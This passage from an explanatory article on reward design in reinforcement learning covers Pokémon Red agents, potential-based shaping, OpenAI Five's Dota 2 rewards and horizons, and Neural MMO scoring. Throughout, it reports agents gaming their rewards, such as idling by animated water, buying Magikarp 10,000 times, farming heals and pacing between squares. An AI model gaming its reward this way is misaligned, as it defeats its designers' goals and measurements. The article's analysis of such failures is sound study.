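Peter Whidden, a programmer who later worked on the 2025 study, had already run into several loopholes in his own project, shown in the video *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, Whidden began by rewarding the agent whenever the screen looked sufficiently different from earlier screens. The agent then stood next to a patch of water, because the water's animation kept producing new pictures. Pleines and colleagues' reward for new coordinates closes this loophole, since an agent that stands still earns nothing from it.

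An agent rewarded only for novelty also ran away from every fight, so Whidden added a reward for the party's total level. A man near Mt. Moon sells a nearly useless fish called Magikarp for a high price, and the agent bought it more than 10,000 times during training because it added five levels to the party at once. Under the formula from 2025, those five levels would earn 2.5 points for a party well below the threshold, again more than an event earns, but only about 0.6 for a party above it.

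The other surprise involved a computer in the Pokémon Center that lets players store creatures. When the agent deposited some of its party there, the total level dropped and it lost a large amount of reward at once. The deposit did no lasting harm, because the agent could have recovered the levels by taking the creatures out again. But training taught it to avoid Pokémon Centers, and it left its party unhealed until Whidden changed the rewards again.

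### Why potentials cancel

The healing loop has a well-known predecessor. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) were training an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal, but it rode in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to shaped rewards that aren't potential-based.

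In symbols, the potential-based bonus for a step from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ(s) is the potential of state s and γ is the agent's usual discount factor. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate term, such as γΦ(s₁) or γ²Φ(s₂), appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. After T steps, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), whatever happened in between.

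If the agent returns to its starting state s₀ after T steps, the sum is (γᵀ − 1)Φ(s₀). This is zero when γ = 1. When γ is below 1, it is exactly what the agent would have received for standing still in s₀ for T steps, so it gains nothing by going round the loop. If the bicycle's potential rises as it gets nearer the goal, the agent loses on the half of the circle that leads away what it gained on the other half.

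If the episode ends in a state with a potential of zero, the whole sum is −Φ(s₀) for every policy, so the best policy doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without more knowledge of the particular game, no other form of bonus is sure to preserve the best policy. A different bonus may still be harmless in a given game, but the designer has to check that game.

The proof requires the potential to be zero at the end of an episode. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential the previous step added, and no step follows the last one to subtract what remains. The potential must also stay the same throughout training, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, so a designer who keeps adjusting it loses the classical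 guarantee.

When a time limit cuts an episode off, a remainder of γᵀΦ(s_T) is left. The navigation tasks in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) stop after 324 steps with γ = 0.99, so the remainder is at most 4 percent of the largest potential. In Pokémon Red, with at least 10,240 steps and γ = 0.997, the remainder is practically zero.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also calculated how much an agent earns from a loop when it is rewarded only for gains in potential, as with the healing reward. It earns half the sum of all the rises and falls. When a creature loses half its health and regains it, the healing total falls by 1.25 and then rises by 1.25, so the agent earns half of 2.5, or 1.25. In their own tasks, an agent had to find the single gap in a wall or in a line of lava, and walking back and forth between two squares could earn about as much as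 reaching the goal. They trained 20 agents with such a bonus, and none learned the task.

### Charging for lost health

The natural fix for the healing loop is to penalize damage at the same rate that healing is rewarded. If the potential is 2.5 times the party's total health, with a healthy creature counting as 1, losing half of one creature's health subtracts about 1.25 from the reward and restoring it adds about 1.25. The agent then gains nothing by letting Bulbasaur and the Zubat keep draining each other. Healing at a Center still brings an immediate reward, so the agent might keep using Centers, which it stopped doing when the researchers deleted the healing reward.

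Suppose the designer leaves γ out of the formula and subtracts 1.25 for the damage and adds 1.25 for the healing. If the nearest Center is 300 steps away, the healing reward is worth only 0.51 at the time of the fight, so the fight lowers the agent's discounted return by 0.74, more than a third of the reward for an event. The exact formula makes up the difference by subtracting slightly less on every step until the injured party heals.

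It also penalizes the agent for keeping its party healthy. Six healthy creatures have a potential of 15, so on each step at full health the agent receives (0.997 − 1) × 15 = −0.045, which is nine times the size of the reward for a new coordinate. The penalty doesn't change which policy is best, but the agent learns from individual steps, and for a long time nearly all of them would be penalized. Counting missing health as a negative potential avoids this, because a healthy party then has a potential of zero. Storing a healthy creature in the Center's computer would also carry no penalty. An injured party would now earn a small bonus on each step until it healed, but this doesn't change the best policy either.

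The greater risk is that the agent learns to avoid fights. An untrained agent rarely completes events, so at first a fight would mostly bring it a penalty for damage. It could avoid that penalty by running from wild creatures and keeping away from trainers, but then it would never gain the levels it needs for Brock. None of Pleines and colleagues' experiments included such a penalty, so whether this would happen in Pokémon Red is unknown. Two results suggest it might. Whidden's agent stopped going to Centers after one kind of loss there, and Wang and Soatto's war-game agents were passive, though their penalties weren't potential-based.

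Khabibullaev and Dandekar found in their lava task that potential-based shaping can teach bad habits early in training. Their potential was −1 at the start and rose towards zero at the goal. Because every end state must have a potential of zero, an agent that walked into lava halfway along immediately received about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about +0.12. The extra rewards came to the same total over the whole episode either way, so dying was never the best policy. But with a potential based on straight-line distance, more than twice as many agents died in the lava early on as with no shaping, and the shaped agents learned no faster. A potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning in that task, but in the task with a wall, some agents that could see only a small area still got stuck in loops and never learned.

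A cruder solution would be to cap the healing reward, so that it shrank sharply after a few dozen heals per episode. The human players in Pleines and colleagues' study healed about 23 times and visited a Center about 12 times on the way through Cerulean City, so the cap would hardly affect play like theirs. It would make most of the Bulbasaur agent's 399 heals worthless, though the agent might still farm the reward until it reached the limit. Unlike a potential, a cap doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same, but it doesn't punish the agent for getting hurt.

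### Penalties for going in circles

A designer can also penalise the looping itself. In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) trained separate agents for three short tasks at the start of Pokémon Red: leaving the house, reaching the tall grass outside town and winning the first battle against a rival. In early experiments, their agents paced between two squares, pressed the A button endlessly or did nothing at all.

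Mudireddy and Patibandla responded with three kinds of penalty for loops. An agent lost a little reward when it visited a square more than three times in an episode, and more after five visits. It also lost reward for repeating a pattern within its last 20 actions, and for repeatedly returning to the same small area. They added further penalties for pressing the same button more than three times in a row. They first tried large penalties, which made training collapse, and ended up with values between 0.02 and 0.2. They also removed the Start and Select buttons, which open menus, after one agent learned to save the game.

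In samples of 1,000 episodes, the share with looping fell from 41.2 percent to 4.7 percent. Mudireddy and Patibandla counted an episode as looping if the agent visited one square more than ten times or set off the pattern detector more than 20 times. The penalties directly discourage both behaviors, so the drop is little evidence of whether the agents got further in the game. With the complete system, the agents left the house in about 65 percent of episodes, reached the grass in about 60 percent and won the battle in about half. The paper gives no success rates without the penalties for comparison.

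The penalties discourage pacing but mostly leave its cause in place, which is that the designers rewarded movement. The published list of rewards still includes 0.2 points per square moved, in any direction, so an agent that steps to the next square and back earns 0.4 points for ending up where it started. Removing that reward, or replacing it with a potential that rises towards the exit, would make pacing worthless without any loop detector. The list also gives 10 points for moving to a new map, in addition to 5 for entering a map for the first time in the episode. If the agent can earn the 10 points repeatedly, walking in and out of a door would earn far more than penalties of 0.2 take away.

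Loop penalties can also discourage sensible play. Players of Pokémon Red often have to retrace their steps, for example to heal or deliver something, and press A repeatedly to get through long conversations. Mudireddy and Patibandla mention that a person sometimes had to step in during dialogue when they tested their agents. They don't say why, but an agent penalized for pressing A repeatedly would probably have trouble there.

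Two of their other changes did address causes. In Pokémon Red, the first press of an arrow key may only turn the character, so that a second press is needed to move it. Agents that sent one press at a time often spun on the spot, so the designers made each movement action send two. They also gave the agent a map of the squares it had already visited, because it otherwise couldn't tell old ground from new. In the exploration task, this raised the number of different squares it visited per episode from 34 to 48 without a penalty.

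### Rewards or scripts

None of Pleines and colleagues' agents got past a tree that blocks the way to the third gym. To remove it, the agent must get a particular item, use it to teach a suitable creature a move called Cut, and select that move from a menu while facing the tree. Nothing earlier in the game calls for any of this. The researchers concluded that the agent would need another reward, and that each added reward risks creating a new loophole.

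A later project aimed to train an agent on the entire game, which takes an average player about 25 hours. It left some of these steps out of the reward and had scripts perform them instead. Its documentation page, *The Environment*, describes scripts that supplied unlimited money, threw away surplus items when the bag was full and taught creatures some of the moves they needed. During development, a script also taught and used Cut automatically, but the team later removed it. The team tried to limit scripts to things that aren't central to the game or that require human background knowledge, such as guessing what a move does from its name. These scripts give the agent no reward to farm, but the agent also doesn't learn the skills they replace.

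The same team changed episodes to run until the agent finished the game or got irretrievably stuck, and from time to time cleared the record of places the agent had already seen. Clearing the record makes old places count as new, so the agent can keep earning exploration rewards throughout a very long game. But it also makes one-time rewards less effective at preventing exploitative play, because an agent that wanders around familiar towns can collect the same rewards again after every clearing. The more often the designers clear the record, the more the agent can earn this way.

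## OpenAI Five: how far ahead a Dota 2 agent looks

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, a team of agents for the game Dota 2, and tested the effect of a longer horizon. The reward had 21 terms, including one for health. A reward for healing trapped some of the Pokémon agents in a cave, but OpenAI Five beat the world champions.

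In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. A team wins by destroying a building called the ancient in the enemy base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy base along three lanes defended by towers. Heroes gain gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and become stronger by spending gold on items and improving their abilities. As in an MMO, building up a character takes time and brings benefits later, but in Dota 2 that progress resets when the game ends.

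A Dota 2 game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five chose an action for each hero on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 decisions per game, compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. Five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes. They learned by self-play, with 80 percent of games against the current version and 20 percent against earlier ones. Scripts bought items and chose which abilities to improve.

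On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. The match used 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out a few items that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI then let the public play against the agents for four days. The agents won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games, though in more than two-fifths of those wins the human players had abandoned the game.

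### What the agents earned

Berner and colleagues rewarded winning, along with many intermediate results that experienced players generally consider good. These are the main terms:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks, a building in the enemy base | 6 | Every hero on the team |
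| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | The hero |
| Gaining or losing health | Up to 2 for a full health bar | The hero |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |
| Landing the killing blow on a creep | −0.16 | The hero |

Kills carry penalties because they also bring gold and experience, which earn a lot of reward by themselves. The penalties only reduce the total, so a killing blow on a creep still earns about 0.4 overall.

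The health term avoids the fault that caused the healing loop in Pokémon Red, because a hero loses reward when it takes damage and gets it back by healing. The term also gives more weight to health when the hero has little left. A hero loses about 0.56 points when it falls from full health to half, and about 1.44 more when it loses the other half.

The reward only loosely resembles potential-based shaping, and Berner and colleagues acknowledge that that method's guarantees don't apply. For example, a hero keeps the reward for gold after spending or losing the gold. An agent that could buy items and sell them back might have learned to earn that reward repeatedly, but scripts handled OpenAI Five's item purchases.

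The agent could also have learned to pursue gold at the expense of winning, since a hero gets as much reward for 833 gold as for a victory. Three adjustments changed how much such rewards counted.

### Opponents, game time and teammates

The first adjustment subtracts the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward. If all ten heroes kill creeps without fighting each other and each earn 2 points a minute, each ends up with zero. OpenAI (2018) explained that this prevents agents from finding "positive-sum situations", in which both teams gain reward. Self-play makes such situations more likely, because the same policy usually controls both teams and could learn to leave its opponents alone.

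The second adjustment depends on game time. Heroes become so powerful that they earn far more gold and kills at the end of a game than at the beginning. Without a correction, training would concentrate on the late game and neglect the opening. Berner and colleagues therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6^(t/10), where t is the number of minutes since the start. These rewards count for 60 percent of their original value after 10 minutes, 36 percent after 20 and 22 percent after 30. Destroying a barracks is nominally worth 6 points, more than a victory, but only 1.3 points at minute 30.

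This scaling should also discourage a winning team from dragging out the game, although Berner and colleagues don't give that as a reason for it. Suppose each hero on the winning team can gain 400 gold a minute more than the average enemy for as long as the team postpones its victory, which earns the hero 2.4 points a minute. At the 14-minute horizon that OpenAI Five eventually had, the unscaled return from waiting forever would be about 34 points, compared with 5 for winning at once. The agents would have had the same incentive to delay as the racing boat in its lagoon. With the scaling, waiting is worth about 4.2 points at minute 30, so winning is better. At minute 20, waiting is still worth about 7 points, more than winning, so the scaling reduces the incentive to delay but doesn't always remove it.

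The third adjustment, "team spirit", controls how much the heroes share their rewards. If ρ is a hero's own reward, ρ̄ is the average over its team, and τ is the team spirit, the hero receives

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

Suppose one hero dies protecting a teammate, who then gains 500 gold. Ignoring all other rewards, including the enemy's, the first hero's own reward is −1, the teammate's is 3 and the other three heroes get nothing, so the team average is 0.4.

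| Team spirit τ | Hero that dies | Teammate that gains the gold | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

When τ is above about 0.71, the sacrifice increases the reward of the hero that makes it. Team spirit also affects the choice between collecting gold and attacking a tower. Every hero receives the full reward for a tower, so averaging doesn't change it, but when τ is 1, a hero keeps only a fifth of the reward for gold it collects. The tower with the smallest reward is then worth as much to a hero as collecting 1,875 gold, compared with 375 when τ is 0.

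Full sharing makes learning harder early in training. Most of a hero's reward then depends on its four teammates' actions, so the hero gets little information about whether its own actions were good. Berner and colleagues raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. In a separate test of the early stages, agents with a τ of 0 learned fastest at first, but those with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them. The researchers expected a τ of 1 to work best later, but the test didn't run long enough to show this.

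### Winning as the only reward

In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues also trained an agent that received a reward only for winning or losing. They measured its skill with TrueSkill, a rating system based on game results. On their scale, random play rates 0, a simple scripted agent about 100 and the version that beat OG 254. A side rated 8.3 points higher than its opponent wins about 80 percent of games.

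The agent reached 155, enough to beat the scripted agent consistently, but it needed much more training than an agent with the shaped reward. The researchers watched some of its games and thought it played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end. In OpenAI's earlier work on a one-on-one version of the game, an agent with only a win-or-loss reward also learned more slowly, by a factor of about ten. It reached the level of semi-professional players but did not match OpenAI's best agent.

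A sparse reward worked in a game of 20,000 steps because every completed game of Dota 2 has a winner, however badly both teams play. Self-play therefore produces wins and losses to learn from at every level of skill. The smith's apprentice from the earlier example, by contrast, would almost never reach its wage by chance.

The win-only agent also needed a long horizon, which OpenAI set at one hour. The shaped agent in the same comparison had a 3-minute horizon, at which a win 45 minutes away would have counted for less than a millionth of its value.

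### From the discount factor to minutes

To express the effective horizon in game time, Berner and colleagues multiply the number of steps by the length of a step:

H = T/(1 − γ)

Here T is 0.133 seconds, the length of four frames at 30 frames per second. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) gives the final γ as 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984. The horizon is therefore 6,300 steps, or 840 seconds (14 minutes).

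| Horizon | γ | Where OpenAI used it | Weight of a reward 5 minutes away | Weight of a win 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.9978 | OpenAI Five, at the start of training | 0.7% | Practically 0 |
| 3 minutes | 0.9993 | Starting point of the horizon experiment | 19% | 0.00003% |
| 6 minutes | 0.9996 | Horizon experiment | 43% | 0.06% |
| 12 minutes | 0.9998 | Horizon experiment | 66% | 2.4% |
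| 14 minutes | 0.9998 | OpenAI Five, at the end of training | 70% | 4% |
| 1 hour | 0.99996 | Agent rewarded only for winning | 92% | 47% |

OpenAI's 2018 post uses half-lives instead of horizons. A half-life is the delay after which a reward counts for half as much. It is about 0.69 times the horizon, so the post's "five minutes" corresponds to a horizon of a little over seven minutes.

Even a 14-minute horizon covers less than a third of a typical game. At the start of the game, a win 45 minutes away is worth 0.2 points, about the same as 33 gold collected immediately. The agents' opening moves therefore depended almost entirely on the shaped rewards.

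### Does a longer horizon help?

In the horizon experiment, Berner and colleagues started with an agent they had trained with a 3-minute horizon. They continued its training in several runs with horizons from 45 seconds to 12 minutes, and measured how often the resulting agents beat the original. One run kept the 3-minute horizon, because additional training alone could raise the win rate.

Win rate rose as the horizon lengthened, up to 12 minutes, though the gains shrank at the longest horizons. The researchers measured wins rather than reward, so the agents were getting better at winning and not only at collecting their shaped reward. A longer horizon would have made the CoastRunners boat more likely to keep circling, but in Dota 2 it led to more wins. This suggests that, over several minutes, the shaped rewards favoured roughly the same play that wins games.

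A later training run shows that the longest horizon wasn't essential. OpenAI trained a new agent, called Rerun, from scratch in the final version of the game and raised its horizon only from 3 to 6 minutes. Rerun used about a fifth of the computing power and won over 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues therefore list the increase from 6 to 14 minutes among the changes that did not matter. However, they believed Rerun would have kept improving, and they had also planned to raise its horizon to 14 minutes.

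OpenAI Five itself started training with a horizon of 1 minute, which was gradually raised to 14. Berner and colleagues expected long-term planning only from skilled agents, which is why they also began the horizon experiment with a trained one. An untrained agent has to learn to hit a creep before it can benefit from planning an attack ten minutes ahead, and a long horizon makes hitting creeps harder to learn. If every step adds an independent random amount to the return, the noise grows with the square root of the horizon, so it is about 3.7 times as large at 14 minutes as at 1 minute. The immediate benefit of hitting the creep stays the same, so averaging out the noise takes 14 times as many samples.

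The agents trained on 34-second segments and estimated the return from everything after that, so they didn't have to wait 14 minutes to learn from an action. If rewards arrive at a steady rate, the estimated part makes up 57 percent of the return at a 1-minute horizon and 96 percent at 14 minutes. The estimates are poor early in training, so an agent that started with a long horizon would learn mostly from bad guesses.

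OpenAI could start with a short horizon and lengthen it gradually because the shaped reward counted gold, experience and damage, which gave the agents something to learn from within a minute. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) points out that designers can't simply lower γ when a task is long and its rewards are sparse.

A more recent experiment found that raising γ helps only up to a point. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) used the same basic learning algorithm as OpenAI Five to train agents on NetHack, a dungeon game that takes successful human players 10,000 to 100,000 turns. The agents' performance improved as γ rose to 0.9995, a horizon of 2,000 steps, but collapsed at higher values. Matthews and colleagues think the estimates of the return became too noisy. OpenAI Five reached a horizon of 6,300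 steps, but it had far more computing power and its horizon grew during training.

Matthews and colleagues also tested an agent with two levels. The upper level, the controller, set the weights of five rewards: exploring, going back upstairs, improving armour, eating and gaining experience. It kept each choice for 1 to 128 steps, while the lower level chose individual actions. Changing the controller's horizon made little difference, although designers often expect such an arrangement to help with long-term planning. Even with a γ close to 0.99, the two-level agent beat the ordinary agent with a γ of 0.9995.

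The two-level agent's advantage seems to have come from better exploration. It regularly visited both branches of the dungeon, while the simplest ordinary agent kept going down, seldom turned back, and missed the entrance to the side branch in more than half of its games. An agent that seems short-sighted may need to try more kinds of behaviour, and a higher γ alone won't make it do so.

The researchers rewarded the agent for revealing new parts of the map rather than for raising NetHack's own score, which an agent can increase forever by killing weak monsters on the first level. The map is finite, so the agent has to move on to earn more.

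### How the agents' play changed

Berner and colleagues summarise what human players said about OpenAI Five's style, but warn that style is difficult to analyse rigorously. Early in training, the agents preferred large group fights to gathering resources for later. If they got an early advantage, they often won in under 20 minutes. If the opponents avoided those fights, the agents fell behind and couldn't recover, and some of their losses lasted more than 45 minutes.

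Later, the agents gave more of the team's resources to their strongest heroes, as human teams do. They still fought in large groups when they were ahead, but avoided fights and gathered resources when they were behind. The final version also used items and slow-recharging abilities more readily than people, who tend to save them for a better opportunity. Nobody tested whether this habit was left over from short-term play or was a good choice, since an ability can't recharge while it is being saved.

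The change from fighting to gathering is consistent with the longer horizon, since a fight pays off quickly and gathered gold helps later. But OpenAI changed many other things over the same ten months, including the rules. At first, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), these couriers constantly brought healing items, which let the heroes keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. So at least part of the aggressive style came from the rules, not the reward or the horizon.

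Shortly before two matches against professionals in August 2018, OpenAI switched to a single, vulnerable courier per team. The agents had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games, but lost both. A reporter for the technology site The Register (2018) thought that they lacked the humans' long-term strategy. The agents' horizon had already reached about seven minutes in June, so a very short horizon is unlikely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI blamed too little training, remaining bugs and the parts of the agents that were still scripted. A second article in The Register (2018) reports that the engineers changed the rewards after the first defeat, but the agents lost again the next day.

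Berner and colleagues also noticed that, at one stage of training, all five heroes stayed together in one lane and fought anyone who approached. This earned more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the team gave up the resources in the other two lanes. The reward already favoured spreading out, so the problem lay in the horizon or in exploration. To correct it, the researchers assigned each hero to randomly chosen lanes during training and subtracted 0.15 points for every second it spent elsewhere. Before time scaling, 34 seconds in the wrong lane lost a hero more reward than a victory earned. A later test suggested that the penalty had hardly been necessary, because agents trained without it learned about as well.

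Raiman and colleagues measured how far ahead events in a game could be predicted from OpenAI Five's internal activity. They trained small additional networks to read the agents' memory and predict, for example, which enemy building a hero would soon help destroy. In 1,000 self-play games, these networks could often predict such events 30 to 90 seconds ahead, and could do so earlier when they read the memory of a more thoroughly trained version. In the first game against OG, the networks predicted an attack on the central towers 55 seconds before it succeeded.

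This is much shorter than the 14-minute horizon, but that horizon only determines how much later rewards count in training. An agent can learn that gold is useful later without planning how to spend it. The prediction networks also had a horizon of only two minutes, which gave less weight to distant events, so they were poorly suited to finding longer plans.

### Why shaping did less harm in Dota 2

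The shaped reward never matched winning perfectly. A bug in an early version gave the agents a large penalty for reaching level 25, yet that version still beat amateur players. Later, a researcher discovered by accident that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made the agent stronger, and it won about 55 percent of its games against the unchanged one. Both earned about the same shaped reward, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had not found the improvement.

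These faults did limited damage, probably in large part because Dota 2 is a contest between two teams. Subtracting the enemy's reward removed the benefit of farming side by side, and a team that collected points while neglecting its base would lose to an opponent that attacked the base. In an MMO, many worthwhile activities benefit everyone involved. If the designer subtracted other players' rewards, two characters who each gained 5 points from a trade would each receive a net reward of zero, and agents would have less reason to cooperate. Team spirit would be easier to transfer, for example to a guild whose members share their rewards, but the designer would have to decide who belongs to the group.

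Dota 2 also has a clear winner, so OpenAI could rate each new version against 83 reference agents and notice when a change in the reward or the horizon made the team worse. The time scaling did not apply to the reward for winning, so that reward became more important relative to gold as a game went on. The designer of an MMO has neither safeguard, because an MMO has no winner.

The third advantage was the amount of training. By June 2018, the agents were playing the equivalent of 180 years of Dota 2 every day, which gave them many chances to discover plans that took several minutes to produce a reward. An MMO developer could train at a similar scale by running thousands of copies of the game at once, if the software and budget allowed it.

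## Neural MMO: what the organisers scored

OpenAI could judge a change to its Dota 2 agents by whether they won more games. Nobody wins an MMO, so the makers of Neural MMO, a research game whose default reward is −1 for dying, had to choose what counted as playing well. They changed their choice three times between 2020 and 2023. They first penalised dying, then awarded points for achievements, then awarded points for outlasting other teams, and finally set each agent a separate task.

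### The world and its rules

The game takes place on a grid of tiles, which a program generates from forest, water, stone and other terrain. In the competitions, 128 agents start around the edge of a map 128 tiles wide. Each agent controls one character. A step represents 0.6 seconds of play, so a standard game of 1,024 steps lasts about ten minutes.

Characters use up food and water over time. They lose health when either runs out and regain it while they have plenty of both. Forest tiles provide food but take time to regrow, while water sources never run out but are found only in some places. Characters can attack each other or computer-controlled characters (NPCs) with melee, ranged or magic attacks. In the competition versions, each style has an advantage over one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors.

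The game also allows longer plans, which Suárez, Isola and colleagues (2023) describe in *Neural MMO 2.0*. A character can gather materials with tools, make ammunition and potions from them, defeat stronger NPCs, and take their armour. Higher skill levels let it use better equipment, and it can trade with every other character through a shared market. A full set of equipment requires several professions in different parts of the map and may take several minutes to acquire.

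### A penalty for dying

In *Neural MMO v1.3* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2020), agents received a reward of −1 when they died and 0 at every other step, with a discount factor of 0.95. That gives an effective horizon of 20 steps, or 12 seconds of play. A death 10 steps away has a weight of 0.95¹⁰, about 0.60, while one 100 steps away has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.006.

Postponing death from step 10 to step 20 therefore raises the return by 0.24, while postponing it from step 100 to step 1,000 raises it by only 0.006. A new character started with 10 units each of food, water and health, and used one unit of food and one of water per step. Without foraging, it ran out of both in ten steps, so an agent could learn to forage even with a short horizon. But it had almost no incentive to train a skill for a fight 100 steps away. The incentive to survive the fight became strong only when it was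 about 10 steps away, which was too late to train.

Setting γ to 1 would have removed the incentive to live longer. The world in version 1.3 never reset during training, so a character's episode ended only when the character died. Without discounting, every episode has a return of −1, whether it lasts 10 steps or 10,000. Sutton and Barto's maze robot had the same problem, because it earned as much for a slow escape as for a fast one. A fixed episode length restores the incentive, since a character that survives to the end avoids the penalty.

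Suarez and colleagues knew this was far from a real MMO, where a decision made 50 hours into the game can affect play 500 hours later. At 0.6 seconds per step, that is 3 million steps. They suggested that intrinsic rewards, which an agent earns for things like novelty, might shorten the timescale over which it has to plan.

Even so, agents trained only to survive learned more than foraging. In the 2021 experiments by Suarez and colleagues, they eventually sought out weak NPCs that don't fight back, which gave them combat experience and equipment. The researchers attribute this to competition between agents. Agents trained in populations of 4, 32 and 256 lived for an average of 89, 144 and 227 steps, and those from larger populations also travelled farther. OpenAI's *Neural MMO*, the 2019 announcement of the first version, had already reported that agents explored more when there were more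 players. When rivals eat the nearby food, an agent has a reason to look elsewhere.

Competition didn't make up for everything the agents failed to learn. In a peaceful setting on maps 1,024 tiles wide, a scripted character that searched for food and water a fixed number of steps ahead survived for 3,224 steps on average, while a trained agent survived for 356. The survival reward already favoured the longer life, so the problem was the agent's time horizon or its learning rather than the reward. In another experiment, teams of four with a shared reward learned nothing significant until the researchers added a reward for attacking other agents.

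### Points for achievements

An agent rewarded for survival has to discover for itself why armour or exploration might be useful. The developers' next objective, the achievement system, scored such things directly. The second Neural MMO competition, held at the AI conference IJCAI 2022, used this system and attracted more than 1,600 submissions. Under the rules described in *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Chen, Suarez and colleagues, 2023), sixteen teams of eight agents shared a map for 1,024 steps, and the team with the most points won.

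| Task | 4 points | 10 points | 21 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel from the start | 32 metres | 64 metres | 127 metres |
| Raise a foraging skill | Level 20 | Level 35 | Level 50 |
| Obtain equipment | Level 1 | Level 10 | Level 20 |
| Defeat other players | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Only the highest level reached in each row counted, so a team could earn at most 84 points. A team got credit if any one member succeeded, which encouraged its agents to specialise.

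A team earned 4 points for defeating its first player, 6 more for its third, 11 more for its sixth, and nothing for its seventh. This prevents grinding, but it also removes the incentive to continue once a team reaches the highest scoring threshold. Raising a foraging skill from 50 to 51 earned no points, even if the extra level would have helped the character later.

The submissions show how directly a precise score can shape play. One team's agents walked in straight lines to maximise their travel points. Another's went straight to the centre of the map, where stronger NPCs carry better equipment. Chen and colleagues saw variety in these strategies and point out that four entrants earned nearly the same score, about 69 points, in different ways. One mostly killed opponents, while another was good at foraging and equipment.

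The organisers were less satisfied in their next report, *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023). They wrote that the exact tasks and an unbalanced combat system had limited interesting behaviour, and that the leading scores were too close to show how the policies differed. Both reports can be right, because although entrants emphasised different tasks, they all had the same four, and the best policies fully accomplished them.

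### Points for outlasting other teams

For the competition at NeurIPS 2022, another AI conference, the organisers removed the explicit tasks and told teams to survive as long as possible. They hoped a sparse goal would leave more room for different strategies. They also added professions, new equipment and the market. From step 240, a damaging fog closed in by one tile every 16 steps, so teams could not stay apart indefinitely.

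The team whose last member survived longest earned 10 points. The next seven teams earned 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and the rest earned nothing. Each final blow against another team's agent added 0.5 points. A team that survived longest and landed five final blows therefore scored 12.5 points.

According to Liu and colleagues, most participants believed that the 10 points for surviving longest would give them a decisive lead, so their agents avoided fights. First place in survival earned 4 points more than second, as much as eight final blows. At half a point each, final blows did not seem worth risking the whole team.

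However, the scoring rewarded fighting more than this suggests. Survival points total 32 per game across all 16 teams. If one team survived intact and players landed every final blow, the 120 defeated agents would be worth 60 points. A team in second place with nine final blows would score 10.5 and beat a surviving team that had landed none. In practice, hunger, NPCs and the fog also killed agents, so fewer points were available from fighting.

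The winner, realikun, took first place in every track by aiming to defeat more opponents. Liu and colleagues explain that cautious teams were at a disadvantage once fighting became unavoidable. An aggressive team could become much stronger than the cautious teams, defeat them and still survive to the end. Fighting therefore earned half a point per final blow and improved the team's chance of earning the 10 points. Avoiding fights protected a team in the short term but left it weaker later.

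Aggression alone didn't guarantee a higher total score. Among the other leading entrants, passerby fought more than doublez and earned more combat points, but it took more damage and survived less often, and their total scores were close. The advantage of fighting also depended on how the other teams played, since an aggressive team has an easier time against 15 cautious teams than against 15 aggressive ones.

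The organisers' own opponents are more direct evidence that rewards affect playing style. Liu and colleagues first trained agents with general rewards for basic skills such as attacking, gathering and escaping the fog. The resulting "reckless" agents fought and traded well but cooperated poorly. Training these agents further with an additional reward produced "ruthless" agents, which were both hostile and cooperative.

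Further training from the same starting point with penalties produced "coward" agents. They avoided strong NPCs, never attacked a more capable rival first, and moved to the edges of the map to pick off opponents as they approached. The ruthless and coward agents had the same early training, so their different rewards probably explain most of the difference in style. None of the three styles follows from a survival goal alone. The report doesn't list the penalties or measure the styles, so a designer can't tell which reward term made the agents cautious.

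Sparse scoring didn't lead agents to use the whole game either. Suárez and colleagues write that even the top entrants had not learned to use all of its systems and that specialisation within teams remained limited. They blame an "overly broad survival objective", which they think always favours a few dominant strategies. This objective had replaced one that the organisers found too narrow.

### A task for every agent

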